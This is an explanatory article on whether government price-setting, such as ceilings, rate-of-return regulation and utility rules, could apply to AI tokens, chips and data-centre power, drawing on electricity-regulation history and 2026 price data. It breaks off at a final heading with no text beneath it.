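# What the Record of Government Price-Setting Shows About Pricing Goods Made Mostly by AI

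## What is an administered price, and why is it proposed for AI?

An administered price is a price that a public authority, or a body it empowers, fixes or limits. Households that buy electricity from a local monopoly usually pay administered prices, as do taxi passengers in cities that set fares. During the Second World War, many governments also set legal maximum prices for everyday goods. Some administered prices are exact figures, while others are only a maximum or a minimum. In many utility industries, the company proposes a list of charges, which the authority approves or sends back.

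The best-known form of administered price is the price ceiling, a legal maximum. Suppose a town's bakers sell 1,000 loaves a day at $3, and the council sets a ceiling of $2. At that price customers want 1,200 loaves, but the bakers find it worth baking only 700, which leaves a shortage of 500. The 700 loaves must then be shared out by some means other than price, such as a queue, coupons or a list that puts the hospital first, which economists call rationing. Bakers who can't charge more may switch to poorer flour, and this decline in quality at the same legal price is called quality erosion. If the council takes all its figures from the bakers' association and comes to serve the bakers' interests, that is capture. Removing the ceiling is called decontrol.

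A ceiling does not have to work out this way. Suppose instead that one baker owns every oven in town, can bake a loaf for $1.50, and charges $3. He bakes fewer loaves than he could, because each extra loaf would lower the price of all the others. Under a $2 ceiling, an extra loaf no longer lowers the price of the others, so he may well bake more, and the town gets more bread at a lower price. Much of the argument over AI prices is about which of the two towns the AI industry resembles.

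Companies already sell AI by the unit, much as power companies sell electricity. The usual unit is the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model reads or writes, and sellers quote prices per million tokens. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water." Sitaraman (2026) quotes him in *AI as a Public Utility* and notes that the idea has become common, with support from very different groups. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, pairs utility regulation with a public jobs programme for workers whom AI displaces. The price of AI would matter more under AI-dominated production, meaning an economy or industry in which AI systems and the machines they run do most of the work. AI's price would then be part of the price of nearly everything else.

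### From chips to finished goods

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer sells to the next, so a government could set a price at any of them.

The bottom layer is the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. An authority could set a price per chip. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, Nvidia designed 80 to 95% of the GPUs that AI companies used, and its H100 chip, released in 2022, cost about $40,000. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured Nvidia's designs. TSMC depended on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits. Those machines cost up to $200 million each.

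The next link is compute, the processing that chips and data centres supply. Many AI developers rent it by the hour from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so the price here would be a rental rate in dollars per GPU-hour. The link after that is the models. A company that has trained a model can sell access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests and get answers back. The natural price at this link is dollars per million tokens, though sellers also charge subscriptions. The last link is the goods and services that people buy, such as a translated manual, a tax return or, in time, perhaps a chair from a factory that AI runs. A ceiling here would resemble the one on bread.

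Setting the price at one link in a supply chain can quickly cause a shortage if prices at other links are free to rise. Suppose a model company rents a GPU for $2 an hour and uses it to produce 4 million tokens an hour, so its chips cost 50 cents per million tokens. A ceiling of 60 cents per million leaves it a margin of 10 cents. If the rental rate rises to $3, the chip cost rises to 75 cents, and the company loses 15 cents on every million tokens it sells. It will serve fewer customers, creating a shortage even though the authority never set the price of chips.

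### What AI costs to build and to run

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the company pays once no matter how many people use the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of this cost for OpenAI's models: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and roughly $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. The marginal cost, or the cost of producing one more unit, is the chip time and electricity needed to answer one more request. It is small compared with the cost of training.

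AI models are expensive to train and cheap to run, which makes a fair price hard to define. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and 20 cents per million tokens to run. If customers buy a billion batches of a million tokens over the model's life, training adds 50 cents to the cost of each batch, and the company must charge an average of 70 cents to break even. If they buy two billion batches, training adds only 25 cents, and the company breaks even at 45 cents. If an authority set the price at the marginal cost of 20 cents, everyone who values a batch at more than that could use the model. But the company would never recover its $500 million and would have little reason to train a successor. At 70 cents, the company would break even on a billion batches, but a customer who values a batch at 40 cents would go without, even though serving them would cost only 20 cents.

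The same arithmetic makes a single seller look efficient. If two companies each spend $500 million on equivalent models and split the billion batches, their average cost is $1.20 a batch. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can serve the whole demand more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. The example slightly overstates the case for a single seller, since two companies rarely build equivalent models, and the second one gives the first a reason to improve.

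Marginal cost also stays low only while a data centre has spare capacity. When some chips are idle, serving one more request costs a little electricity. When all of them are busy, one more request displaces another customer's, as on a power grid at peak demand, and adding capacity requires more chips. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2023 estimate that Microsoft might have needed more than 20,000 servers, each with eight GPUs, to offer ChatGPT to everyone who used its Bing search engine. At the $200,000 a server they give, the hardware alone would cost $4 billion, far more than the cost of training any model on Grogan's list.

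### The case for a public utility

American law has never had a strict test for what counts as a public utility. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, compares the judgment to spotting a family resemblance. Public utilities have included railways, telephones and electricity, but also grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. They tend to supply an input that many other activities need. They also tend to sell services, which customers cannot easily buy elsewhere and resell, and this gives the provider power over the customer. And something weakens competition among them, such as natural monopoly, a service that becomes more valuable as more people join it, or a high cost of switching to another provider.

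AI fits the first of these well, since firms in almost every industry can use it as an input. Narechania and Sitaraman base their argument about competition partly on concentration in chips and cloud computing and partly on a feedback loop in models. The first successful model draws users, their use generates data that improves the model, and the better model draws more users. They also think the AI industry's structure is stable enough to regulate even while the technology changes fast.

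Narechania and Sitaraman's evidence on switching costs comes mostly from the cloud. Providers' systems do not work together, staff learn one system and not another, contracts run for several years, and providers charge "egress fees" to customers who move their data out. *The AI Technology Stack* (2025), from the Washington research centre Equitable Growth, also describes cloud computing as an oligopoly whose barriers to switching lock customers in. Narechania and Sitaraman also cite an estimate by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, that the fifty largest public software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by building their own computing platforms. Most of them stayed with the cloud anyway. This suggests that switching is difficult, but the estimate comes from an investor and dates from 2021.

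*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines how an AI supplier's market power affects the firms and consumers that depend on it. It models a country that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier, which charges a usage fee that rises with use and an access fee that a firm must pay to use the AI at all. The usage fee raises prices. If firms in an industry price 25% above marginal cost, a product with a marginal cost of $4 sells for $5, and a usage fee that adds $1 to the cost of each product raises the price to $6.25. The access fee reduces the number of firms. Suppose each firm pays $1 million a year for its licence and AI access together. At a price of $5 and a margin of $1, it must sell a million units to break even, so an industry in which customers spend $100 million a year has room for 20 firms. If a higher access fee raises each firm's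 annual payment to $2 million, there is room for 10, and customers have fewer products to choose from.

In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a supplier facing a cap on one fee takes its profit through the other, so a ceiling on the price per token alone would encourage higher subscription fees or minimum purchases. They conclude that regulating both fees, together with policies that find work for displaced workers, can raise national welfare. The model is theoretical and uses no market data. Its results depend on the assumption that the AI supplier's profits leave the country, so it fits a country that imports its AI better than it fits the United States.

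Much of what is called utility regulation would let sellers set their own price levels. Narechania and Sitaraman's first choice is structural separation, which keeps a company out of certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman would keep cloud companies out of businesses that depend on the cloud. Their second choice is equal access, which requires a provider to serve all comers and publish one price for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* draws on the same railway history, in which large shippers such as Standard Oil secretly got rebates of up to 50% while farmers paid full price. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes a proposal to apply the equal access principle to AI models, with a rule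 against unreasonable differences in access, speed, cost and quality among similar customers. Its test case is Windsurf, a coding tool that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

Direct rate setting goes further. The traditional American method lets a firm recover its approved costs plus an allowed percentage return on its capital. Narechania and Sitaraman include rate setting among the available tools but argue for it far less than for separation and equal access. Evidence for a rule against secret rebates does not automatically support a ceiling on token prices, so each needs its own defence.

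### Objections

Adam Thierer makes the opposing case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different models, products and business plans, and customers' choices show which ones work. He argues that government control would replace this process with political decisions about which firms deserve support and which technical approaches go ahead. His main target is public ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies. He accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, so how much price regulation of private firms he would reject is unclear. His argument still has some force against price regulation, because an authority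 that fixes the price of a new model has to decide what the model is worth before many customers have tried it.

Grogan disputes that a few companies hold a lasting advantage. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough chips can then run those open-weight models. Grogan's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that matched OpenAI's o1. Its reported training cost was under $6 million, about a thousandth of what the head of Anthropic had projected for leading models of that period. If rivals can catch up that cheaply, the large fixed cost no longer protects the leading companies. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the cost of a training run leaves out the research and failed attempts that came before it, but the general point would hold even if the figure were much higher.

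Narechania and Sitaraman had already answered this argument. Openness comes in degrees, and the licence for Meta's Llama 3.1 required Meta's approval for any product with more than 700 million users. Open models also depend on chips and cloud computing, as other models do, and do nothing to reduce concentration there. A large company can even use openness to strengthen its position, as Google did with Android, an open phone system that has only one serious rival. The two sides seem to be discussing different parts of the supply chain, since Grogan's evidence is about models and the reply is strongest on chips and cloud computing.

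Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, objects on different grounds in *Public Utility for What?* (2026). She argues that the utility model deals well with access to a service and its outputs, but badly with how a system works inside and where its inputs come from. She does not think AI needs less governing. Her examples are models that present fiction as fact and models that produce antisocial content, and she traces both problems to the vast stores of online behavioural data used in training. Setting a fair price per token would not change either. Cohen notes that energy and water regulation had the same trouble when the problem became what went into the system. She also finds that scholars use "public utility" sometimes for a kind of resource and sometimes for a kind of regulation, which leaves it unclear what a law on the subject would require.

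### What prices did in 2026

Token prices fell steeply in 2026, while the price of renting the chips that produce them rose. No single figure describes either market, and the published indexes measure different things.

Ramp, a corporate spending company, tracks what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) gives Ramp's figures up to early September. Silicon Data publishes a market average weighted by sales volume, and *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports both indexes as of late October. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) compares token prices with rental prices for GPU chips up to late November.

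| Index | What it measures | Peak | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, September report | Effective price per million tokens that businesses pay | $1.15 (March) | 68 cents, down 41% |
| Ramp, October report | The same | $1.22 (late February) | Down 48% |
| Silicon Data token index | Volume-weighted price per million tokens | $2.07 (late May) | Under $1, down 54% |
| GPU rental prices | The cost of renting AI chips | None reported | Up over the year |

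The average price of tokens can fall by more than sellers cut their prices if customers switch to cheaper models. Suppose half of all tokens come from a model that charges $2 per million and half from one that charges 40 cents. The average is $1.20. If customers switch until the expensive model supplies only a quarter, the average drops by a third, to 80 cents, though neither seller has changed its price. Roytburg reports a similar shift in 2026, when the most advanced models' share of usage on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Sellers also cut prices. OpenAI took 80% off one of its models, and the average that its customers paid fell by 38% from 1 August, to 48 cents. Longer tasks added to the decline, because an AI agent that works for hours rereads much of the same material, and sellers charge far less for tokens they have stored from an earlier pass.

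Phillips gives cheaper open models as another cause. Roytburg's figures give this less support, since only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open or Chinese models. Ramp's index also covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer who switches to an open model drops out of the index rather than lowering it. Open models may still have pushed the two companies to cut their prices, but the index cannot show whether they did.

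The 2026 figures weaken the case for a ceiling on token prices. A ceiling of $1.15 set in March would have been 47 cents above the average price by September and had almost no effect. Switching costs at this link also look low. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Phillips that business spending on AI is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can move between providers in a month when a new model comes out. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of captive customers, but it does not affect the evidence on cloud contracts, which are a different purchase. A lower average price does not mean that everyone can afford enough AI, either. Wheeler (2026) warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access.

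It is harder to judge whether the low prices can last. Phillips argues that the industry sells AI for less than it costs to provide, and that the gap is widening as chip rents rise and OpenAI and Anthropic fight for market share. If that is right, some sellers may fail or merge, and the survivors may have the market power that the utility case assumes. Rising chip rents do not prove it, though. If the $2 GPU-hour from the earlier example rises to $3 while better software doubles its output to 8 million tokens, the cost per million tokens falls from 50 cents to 37.5. Outsiders can see rents and token prices but know much less about output per chip. Rents could also be rising because chips are scarce or because the few companies that control them have the power to charge more. A ceiling would produce queues if chips are scarce, but would help buyers if those companies are using their power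 to raise rents.

### Four features that decide whether an old record carries over

Most of the evidence on administered prices comes from industries that are not much like AI. Four features of an industry largely determine whether its record is a useful guide.

The harm a price ceiling does depends largely on how fast supply can grow. If sellers can't add capacity for years, a ceiling mostly moves money from sellers to buyers in the meantime, and the authority has to ration a nearly fixed stock. If sellers could have expanded quickly, the public loses the output they would have added. Both conditions apply to AI, because a company can serve more tokens from the same chips within weeks by improving its software, but making more chips requires factories, which depend on machines that only ASML makes.

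A regulator also needs to see costs. A power company buys coal or gas at prices that others can check, and its plant is in plain view. An AI company's largest bill may come from a cloud provider that is also its investor. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, as Grogan recounts, and Anthropic buys chips and cloud services from Amazon. Because the two companies are partners, the prices they charge each other need not match the cost of the work. Microsoft and OpenAI have a similar relationship. To learn what a million tokens cost to produce, a regulator would have to examine the cloud provider's own costs as well as the contract prices.

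The number of products matters because officials have to set a price for each one. Electricity is close to a single product. Tokens are many products, because every seller has several models and each model may have separate prices for text it reads, writes and stores. A staff of ordinary size could still keep a list of those prices. But there are millions of final goods, and if AI did most of the production, new ones could appear faster than officials could describe them.

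Finally, the costs and quality of AI change quickly. A price that an authority sets after a year of hearings can work well enough in an industry whose costs move by a few per cent a year, but Ramp's index fell 41% in about six months. Quality also changes, and selling by the token hides this. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whoever generates it, but a million tokens from a strong model and a million from a weak one are different products, and a company held to a fixed price per token can change which model its customers get.

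## How does a regulator turn a company's costs into a price?

American states set most electricity and gas prices by rate-of-return regulation, the traditional method of approved costs plus an allowed return on capital. Each utility gets a local monopoly, and in exchange a state commission decides what it may charge. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* calls the calculation "one big division problem", with the company's costs on top and the units it sells underneath:

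price = (operating costs + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × rate base) ÷ units sold

The rate base is the capital on which the company may earn its return, such as power plants, wires and buildings, minus whatever customers have already paid back through depreciation. If a $20 million substation lasts 20 years, the company adds $1 million a year to the costs it recovers from customers. Fuel, wages and rent go into the price at cost, as Ellis (2025) explains in *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital*, so the company's profit comes only from the return on the rate base.

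A hypothetical AI company spends $6 billion a year on electricity, staff and other running costs. It has just bought $20 billion of chips and buildings. The commission expects them to last four years and allows a 10% return. The company sells 10 quadrillion tokens a year, or 10 billion batches of a million. Leaving out taxes, its first-year price is $1.30 per million tokens. If the commission expected the chips and buildings to last only two years, the price would be $1.80.

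| First year | Four-year life | Two-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $6bn | $6bn |
| Depreciation | $5bn | $10bn |
| Return (10% of $20bn) | $2bn | $2bn |
| Total | $13bn | $18bn |
| Price per million tokens | $1.30 | $1.80 |

The price falls in later years because customers have paid back part of the rate base. With a four-year asset life, it would be $1.25 in the second year if nothing else changed.

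In the AI example, the price depends far more on how long the chips last than on the rate of return. Changing the allowed return by one percentage point moves the price by 2 cents, while halving the chips' life adds 50 cents. Depreciation and the return are closer in size for power companies, because their wires last for decades. In Ellis's breakdown of revenue at San Diego Gas & Electric, a Californian utility, depreciation is 25% and payments to lenders and shareholders are 22%. In the AI example, depreciation is 38% and the return is 15%.

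If the commission misjudges how long the chips will be useful, shareholders or customers lose money. Suppose it spreads the chips' cost over four years, but better chips make them worthless after two. The company has then recovered only $10 billion of its $20 billion, and either its shareholders lose the rest or customers keep paying for machines that no longer run. If the commission spreads the cost over two years and the chips run for four, early customers pay the full cost of the chips and later customers get their tokens for 60 cents. Commissions have decades of records on how long electrical transformers last, but nothing comparable for the latest AI chips.

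The full formula also includes income tax on the company's profit, which customers pay. At the combined federal and state rate of 26% that Ellis uses, a dollar of profit for shareholders costs customers about $1.35.

### The rate case

A commission fills in the formula during a rate case, a formal proceeding with evidence and witnesses. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) describe the steps in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*. The company submits its planned spending for the next few years, and the commission removes whatever it finds imprudent. Most of the cost figures come from a single twelve-month period, called the test year. The proceeding takes about ten months on average, and the resulting prices last a little over three years.

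At the pace token prices fell in 2026, an AI company's test-year figures could be badly out of date before the hearings ended. One way to avoid the delay is a price cap, which a formula adjusts between reviews.

Sales are as hard to forecast as costs. Suppose the commission sets the price at $1.30 per million tokens and sales then double, while the company's costs rise by only $2 billion. The company collects $26 billion against costs of $15 billion. If sales halve and running costs fall to $4 billion, the company needs $2.20 per million tokens to recover its costs. Electricity customers facing an increase like that usually cannot switch sellers, but businesses that buy tokens can. When they leave, fewer customers share the same fixed costs, which pushes the price up again. So the formula can ensure that a company recovers its costs only if its customers are captive, and token buyers in 2026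 did not look captive.

### From fair value to a fair return

A commission can't simply pick a low figure for the rate base. The U.S. Constitution bars the government from taking property without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court has long treated a price that is too low as a taking.

In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court struck down maximum freight rates that Nebraska had set for its railways. It held that a company may earn a fair return on the fair value of the property it uses for the public. To find that value, a commission had to weigh, among other things, the property's original cost, the cost of rebuilding it, the market value of the company's shares and bonds, and what the company could earn under the rates in question. This test was partly circular, because the value of a railway's shares depends on the rates it may charge, which the commission was trying to set. The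 economist Arthur Hadley once remarked that he could recall only one economist who had agreed with the courts on this.

Justice Louis Brandeis proposed a simpler test in 1923, in a separate opinion in a case about telephone rates. He argued that the Constitution guarantees a company the chance to earn "the reasonable cost of conducting the business", including what it must pay to attract capital. The Court adopted a similar view in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944). Hope had put the cost of rebuilding its property at $97 million. The commission started from what the company had actually spent, arrived at a rate base of about $34 million and allowed a return of 6.5%. The Court upheld the decision, holding that the end result had to be reasonable, whatever method the commission used. The return had to match what investors could earn on businesses with similar risks and keep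 the company's credit sound.

*Hope* left commissions free to choose a method. Three decades later, some used original cost, some the cost of reproducing the property, and others a value in between, according to *The Effect of "Fair Value" Rate Base Valuation in Telephone Regulation* (1976).

The choice between original cost and reproduction cost would make a large difference for AI. Suppose that a year after the invented company spends its $20 billion, equally good equipment costs $12 billion. After a year's depreciation, the rate base on original cost is $15 billion, and customers will repay the whole purchase. On reproduction cost it is $9 billion, and the shareholders absorb the fall. If a chip shortage instead raises the price of the same equipment to $28 billion, the rate base on reproduction cost is $21 billion, and customers pay a return on money that nobody spent. Under *Hope*, a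 regulator could probably use either method, provided that the return made up for the risk.

### How high should the return be?

Utilities raise roughly half their money by borrowing and half from shareholders. The cost of borrowing is easy to look up, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that companies get nearly the figure they request. The dispute is over the return on equity, the percentage that a commission allows on the shareholders' half, where they found that companies asked for about a percentage point more than they got. Commissions allowed electric utilities an average of 9.84% in the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). If the other half of the money is debt at 5%, the return on the whole rate base is about 7.4%.

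Nobody can observe what shareholders require, so commissions estimate it. A common tool is the capital asset pricing model:

cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is the return on a very safe investment, such as a government bond. The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general, and beta measures how strongly one company's shares move with the market. With a risk-free rate of 4%, a beta of 0.6 and a premium of 5%, the cost of equity is 7%, but a beta of 0.9 and a premium of 7% raise it to 10.3%. Companies' experts tend to argue for the higher assumptions and consumer advocates for the lower ones. The cost of equity would be even harder to estimate for an AI company, because a commission would have few similar businesses to compare it with.

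Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compared the returns that American commissions allowed between 1980 and 2022 with several estimates of this kind. In their central case, the allowed return on equity was generally 2 to 5 percentage points too high over the past three decades. Assumptions more favourable to the utilities reduce the gap to between half a point and 2 points. British regulators allowed up to 4 points less than American ones over the same period, and British utilities still attracted investment, though the two countries' utilities differ in many ways.

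Timing explains part of the gap. Utilities can usually choose when to file a new case, and they waited longer when the existing return suited them. Each extra year was associated with a gap about 0.14 points wider. Allowed returns also rose quickly when interest rates rose and fell slowly when rates fell. Commissions tended to round to whole numbers, and utilities' influence over them may also have contributed. An AI company with falling costs would have a stronger reason to delay than any of these utilities, since it would gain on every part of the formula, not only the return. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis recommend a fixed schedule of reviews, which would keep the company from choosing the date.

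### Why a generous return rewards overbuilding

Averch and Johnson's theoretical paper *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) shows that a monopoly under a limit on its rate of return will use too much capital for the amount it produces. The paper applies this theory to the American telephone and telegraph industry.

Suppose the regulator lets the AI company earn 10% a year on its investment, but investors would supply the money for 8%. If the company builds another $10 billion of data centres, it earns a return of $1 billion a year on them, while the capital costs $0.8 billion. The shareholders keep the other $0.2 billion a year, whether or not customers needed the data centres.

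The same gap distorts the choice between two ways of doing a job. Suppose the company needs more capacity, and can either buy $10 billion of chips or pay engineers $1 billion a year to get the same extra output from the chips it has. The new chips would cost customers $3.5 billion in the first year: $2.5 billion of depreciation plus the $1 billion return. The engineers are far cheaper, but the company isn't allowed to earn a profit on their salaries, so it buys the chips. This would be expensive in AI, where better software is often the quickest way to serve more tokens.

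Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company may expand into other regulated markets at a loss. Suppose the AI company puts the $10 billion into a translation service that earns $0.1 billion a year less than the 8% cost of that capital. If the commission counts all the company's capital in one rate base, the company can collect 10% on the $10 billion by raising the price of its main service. The main customers then pay an extra $0.3 billion a year, of which $0.1 billion covers the loss and $0.2 billion goes to shareholders as surplus. A competing translation firm might go out of business even if its costs are lower.

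A company has this incentive to overbuild only if its allowed return is above its true cost of capital. If the two are equal, it gains nothing by overbuilding but has no reason to economise either. If the allowed return is lower, the company loses money on every new plant and will avoid building. Delay between rate cases also weakens the incentive, since the company keeps whatever it saves until the next case.

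Economists have tested the theory since the 1970s with mixed results. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis describe the earlier evidence as weak, partly because many studies had small samples or compared different companies at one moment. Rothwell and Eastman, in *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return*, found that almost all the tests had used the returns utilities earned as a stand-in for the returns commissions allowed. But utilities did not earn their allowed returns after 1974, and after 1979 they earned less than the cost of capital, which left them no incentive to overbuild. Many of those studies were therefore weak tests of the theory.

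Dunkle Werner and Jarvis followed the same utilities from one rate case to the next. When the gap between a utility's allowed return on equity and the yield on government bonds widened by one percentage point, its capital grew by 3 to 4%, or 2 to 4% in the published version of the paper, *Rate of return regulation revisited* (2026). Operating costs did not clearly rise, which is consistent with the theory. This is the best evidence so far for the Averch–Johnson effect, but it isn't conclusive, because a commission that wants more building may grant a higher return, and some of the growth may be existing equipment that utilities moved onto their own books.

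### Did regulation make electricity cheaper?

Some overbuilding might be acceptable if customers still paid less than an unregulated monopoly would charge. George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested this in 1962 by comparing electricity prices across American states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states had no regulation. After allowing for income, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydropower, they found that prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. The paper helped shift economists from assuming that regulation worked to measuring whether it did.

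Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, reran the original data and found that the estimate was wrong. Stigler and Friedland had miscoded the variable for regulation and used the wrong kind of logarithm, he wrote in an essay that the Chicago Booth Review (1993) published in edited form. The corrected figures imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. But the result was still statistically weak, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or with none. Power companies in the 1920s were growing fast, which makes them a somewhat better match for AI than the slow-growing utilities of recent decades.

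In *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007) studied costs instead of prices at fossil-fuel power plants from 1981 to 1999, as some states prepared to replace rate-of-return regulation with competition. Efficiency improved most at investor-owned plants in those states and least at publicly owned plants, which the reforms largely left alone. An earlier working paper, which Giberson quotes in *Benefits Of Restructuring The Electric Industry In The Us*, estimated the saving at about 5% of labour and non-fuel operating costs. Companies earned no return on operating costs, so the Averch–Johnson effect doesn't explain this saving. A more likely explanation is that a company that can pass on its costs has little reason to cut them.

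Five per cent is a modest saving for a power plant, where there may not be much more to save. The possible savings in AI are much larger, so a company that was slow to find them could cost its customers far more.

### Why estimates of the overpayment differ

Estimates of how much American utility customers overpay range from about $7 billion a year (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis) to about $50 billion (Ellis). Ellis's estimate comes from a brief for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies. Macey (2026), a law professor at Yale, cites both estimates in *Your electricity bill keeps rising. Here's what's actually causing it*.

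Ellis estimates utilities' excess profits from their share prices. If a company earns exactly its cost of capital, its shares should be worth about what shareholders have invested. In November 2024 investors valued American utilities at 2.3 times that amount, and Ellis treats any ratio above 1 as a sign of excess profit. On this reasoning, about 57%, or $40 billion, of the utilities' $71 billion of expected profits was excess. Tax on those profits raises the cost to customers to $55 billion, which he rounds to about $50 billion. That is 13.6% of the utilities' revenue and more than $300 a year for an average household.

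Dunkle Werner and Jarvis instead estimate the return shareholders require, subtract it from the allowed return, and multiply the difference by the capital it applies to. Their central estimate is $7.2 billion a year, with a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion under different assumptions. About $6.2 billion of the central estimate comes from the high return itself and about $1 billion from extra capital, which suggests that overbuilding costs customers much less than the high return that encourages it.

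The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The $7 billion is an average over three decades, in 2019 dollars, and for much of that time utilities owned far less than they do now. Ellis puts shareholders' investment in utilities at $660 billion in 2023, so every percentage point of excess return now costs customers $6.6 billion a year before tax. If the excess is still 2 to 5 points, customers overpay by $13 billion to $33 billion a year.

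Ellis's method probably overstates the rest. Dividing a 9.8% return by 2.3 implies that shareholders would accept about 4.3%. American Affairs reports that utilities were paying nearly 5% on ten-year debt in 2026, and shareholders would want more than lenders get because they are paid after them. Ellis acknowledges that share prices also reflect expected growth and calls the effect modest, but under his own formula, growth of 3% a year cuts the $55 billion to about $38 billion. The most likely figure for the mid-2020s is between the two headline numbers.

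The American Economic Liberties Project has proposed setting the return without the models. Its draft state law, *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026), would require utilities to sell new shares by auction and commissions to use as a reference the return that bidders accepted. This might suit AI companies better than utilities, since a commission would have little other evidence for setting an AI company's return.

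### Who pays for the data centres' power?

After a commission settles the total, it must divide that amount among customers who share the same plants and wires. AI has made this division contentious because data centres need so much electricity that utilities must build new capacity to serve them.

Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so everyone pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then asks for another 2 billion. If the utility has spare capacity and can serve it for $100 million, the average price falls to about 9.2 cents for everyone. If the utility has to build, and the extra cost is $400 million, the average rises to about 11.7 cents and households pay 17% more. Charging the data centre a separate rate of 20 cents would keep the household price at 10.

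Between 2019 and 2024, North Dakota had the country's fastest growth in electricity demand and its steepest fall in retail prices, which American Affairs attributes to grid capacity left over from earlier oil booms. The magazine argues that such conditions have mostly gone. Since the start of 2019, prices have risen 152% for wires and cables and 89% for transformers, compared with 29% for consumer prices generally. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites a projection that residential rates will rise by 15 to 40% by 2030 unless states change how they charge data centres.

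Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, created a separate class in November 2025 for customers that demand 25 megawatts or more. These customers must sign contracts for at least 14 years and post collateral. They must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and 60% of the generation, whether they use it or not. A data centre that contracts for 100 megawatts and never opens would still owe the charges on 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution and 60 megawatts of generation. Other customers would bear the remaining charges unless the utility found another buyer for the capacity. Ohio requires large new customers to pay for all the construction they make necessary.

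The rules on unused power matter because many planned data centres may never be built. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the large data centres announced for 2026 might not materialise. Shareholders sometimes bear such losses. In 1989 the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania bar utilities from charging customers for nuclear plants they had started to pay for and then cancelled. But a utility that expects to bear these losses may not build at all.

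In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the generation they need, to pay for the grid upgrades that serve their data centres, and to pay "whether they use the electricity or not". The last promise goes further than Virginia's minimum payments. But the pledge is not a law, and state commissions set retail electricity rates. By July 2026 a few states had put only parts of it into law or regulation. Georgia's legislature had considered but not passed a bill to protect ordinary customers, and Texas had required data centres to pay for their connections but rejected a separate rate for them. Klaus and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, want states to write the pledge into binding rules. Brookings receives donations from four of the companies that signed.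 American Affairs adds that most states protect local monopolies in ways that make it illegal for the companies to supply their own power.

The magazine proposes replacing the cost formula with an auction. A grid operator would publish the capacity it could add, and data centres would submit binding bids for it. The operator would add the capacity only if the bids covered the extra cost, and any surplus would reduce other customers' bills. Bidding would also discourage developers from filing several requests for one data centre, which they do now because utilities mostly serve requests in order of arrival. In Texas, data centres had asked for 149 gigawatts of connections on a system whose peak demand is just under 90 gigawatts.

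Higher power prices for data centres would raise the price of AI. If electricity makes up $1 billion of the invented company's running costs, doubling the price it pays for power adds 10 cents to the price of a million tokens.

Regulators of AI prices would also have to divide shared costs, because the same chips may serve free users, paying businesses and the company's researchers. If a quarter of the invented company's chips did research and the commission excluded them, the yearly capital charge would fall from $7 billion to $5.25 billion, and the price of a million tokens from $1.30 to about $1.13. Including them would make today's customers pay for the next model, which may be a sensible way to recover the cost of training it. But if the commission excluded research chips, the company would gain by classing them as serving customers, and chips can switch between the two jobs within minutes.

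## Can a price cap keep up when costs fall very fast?

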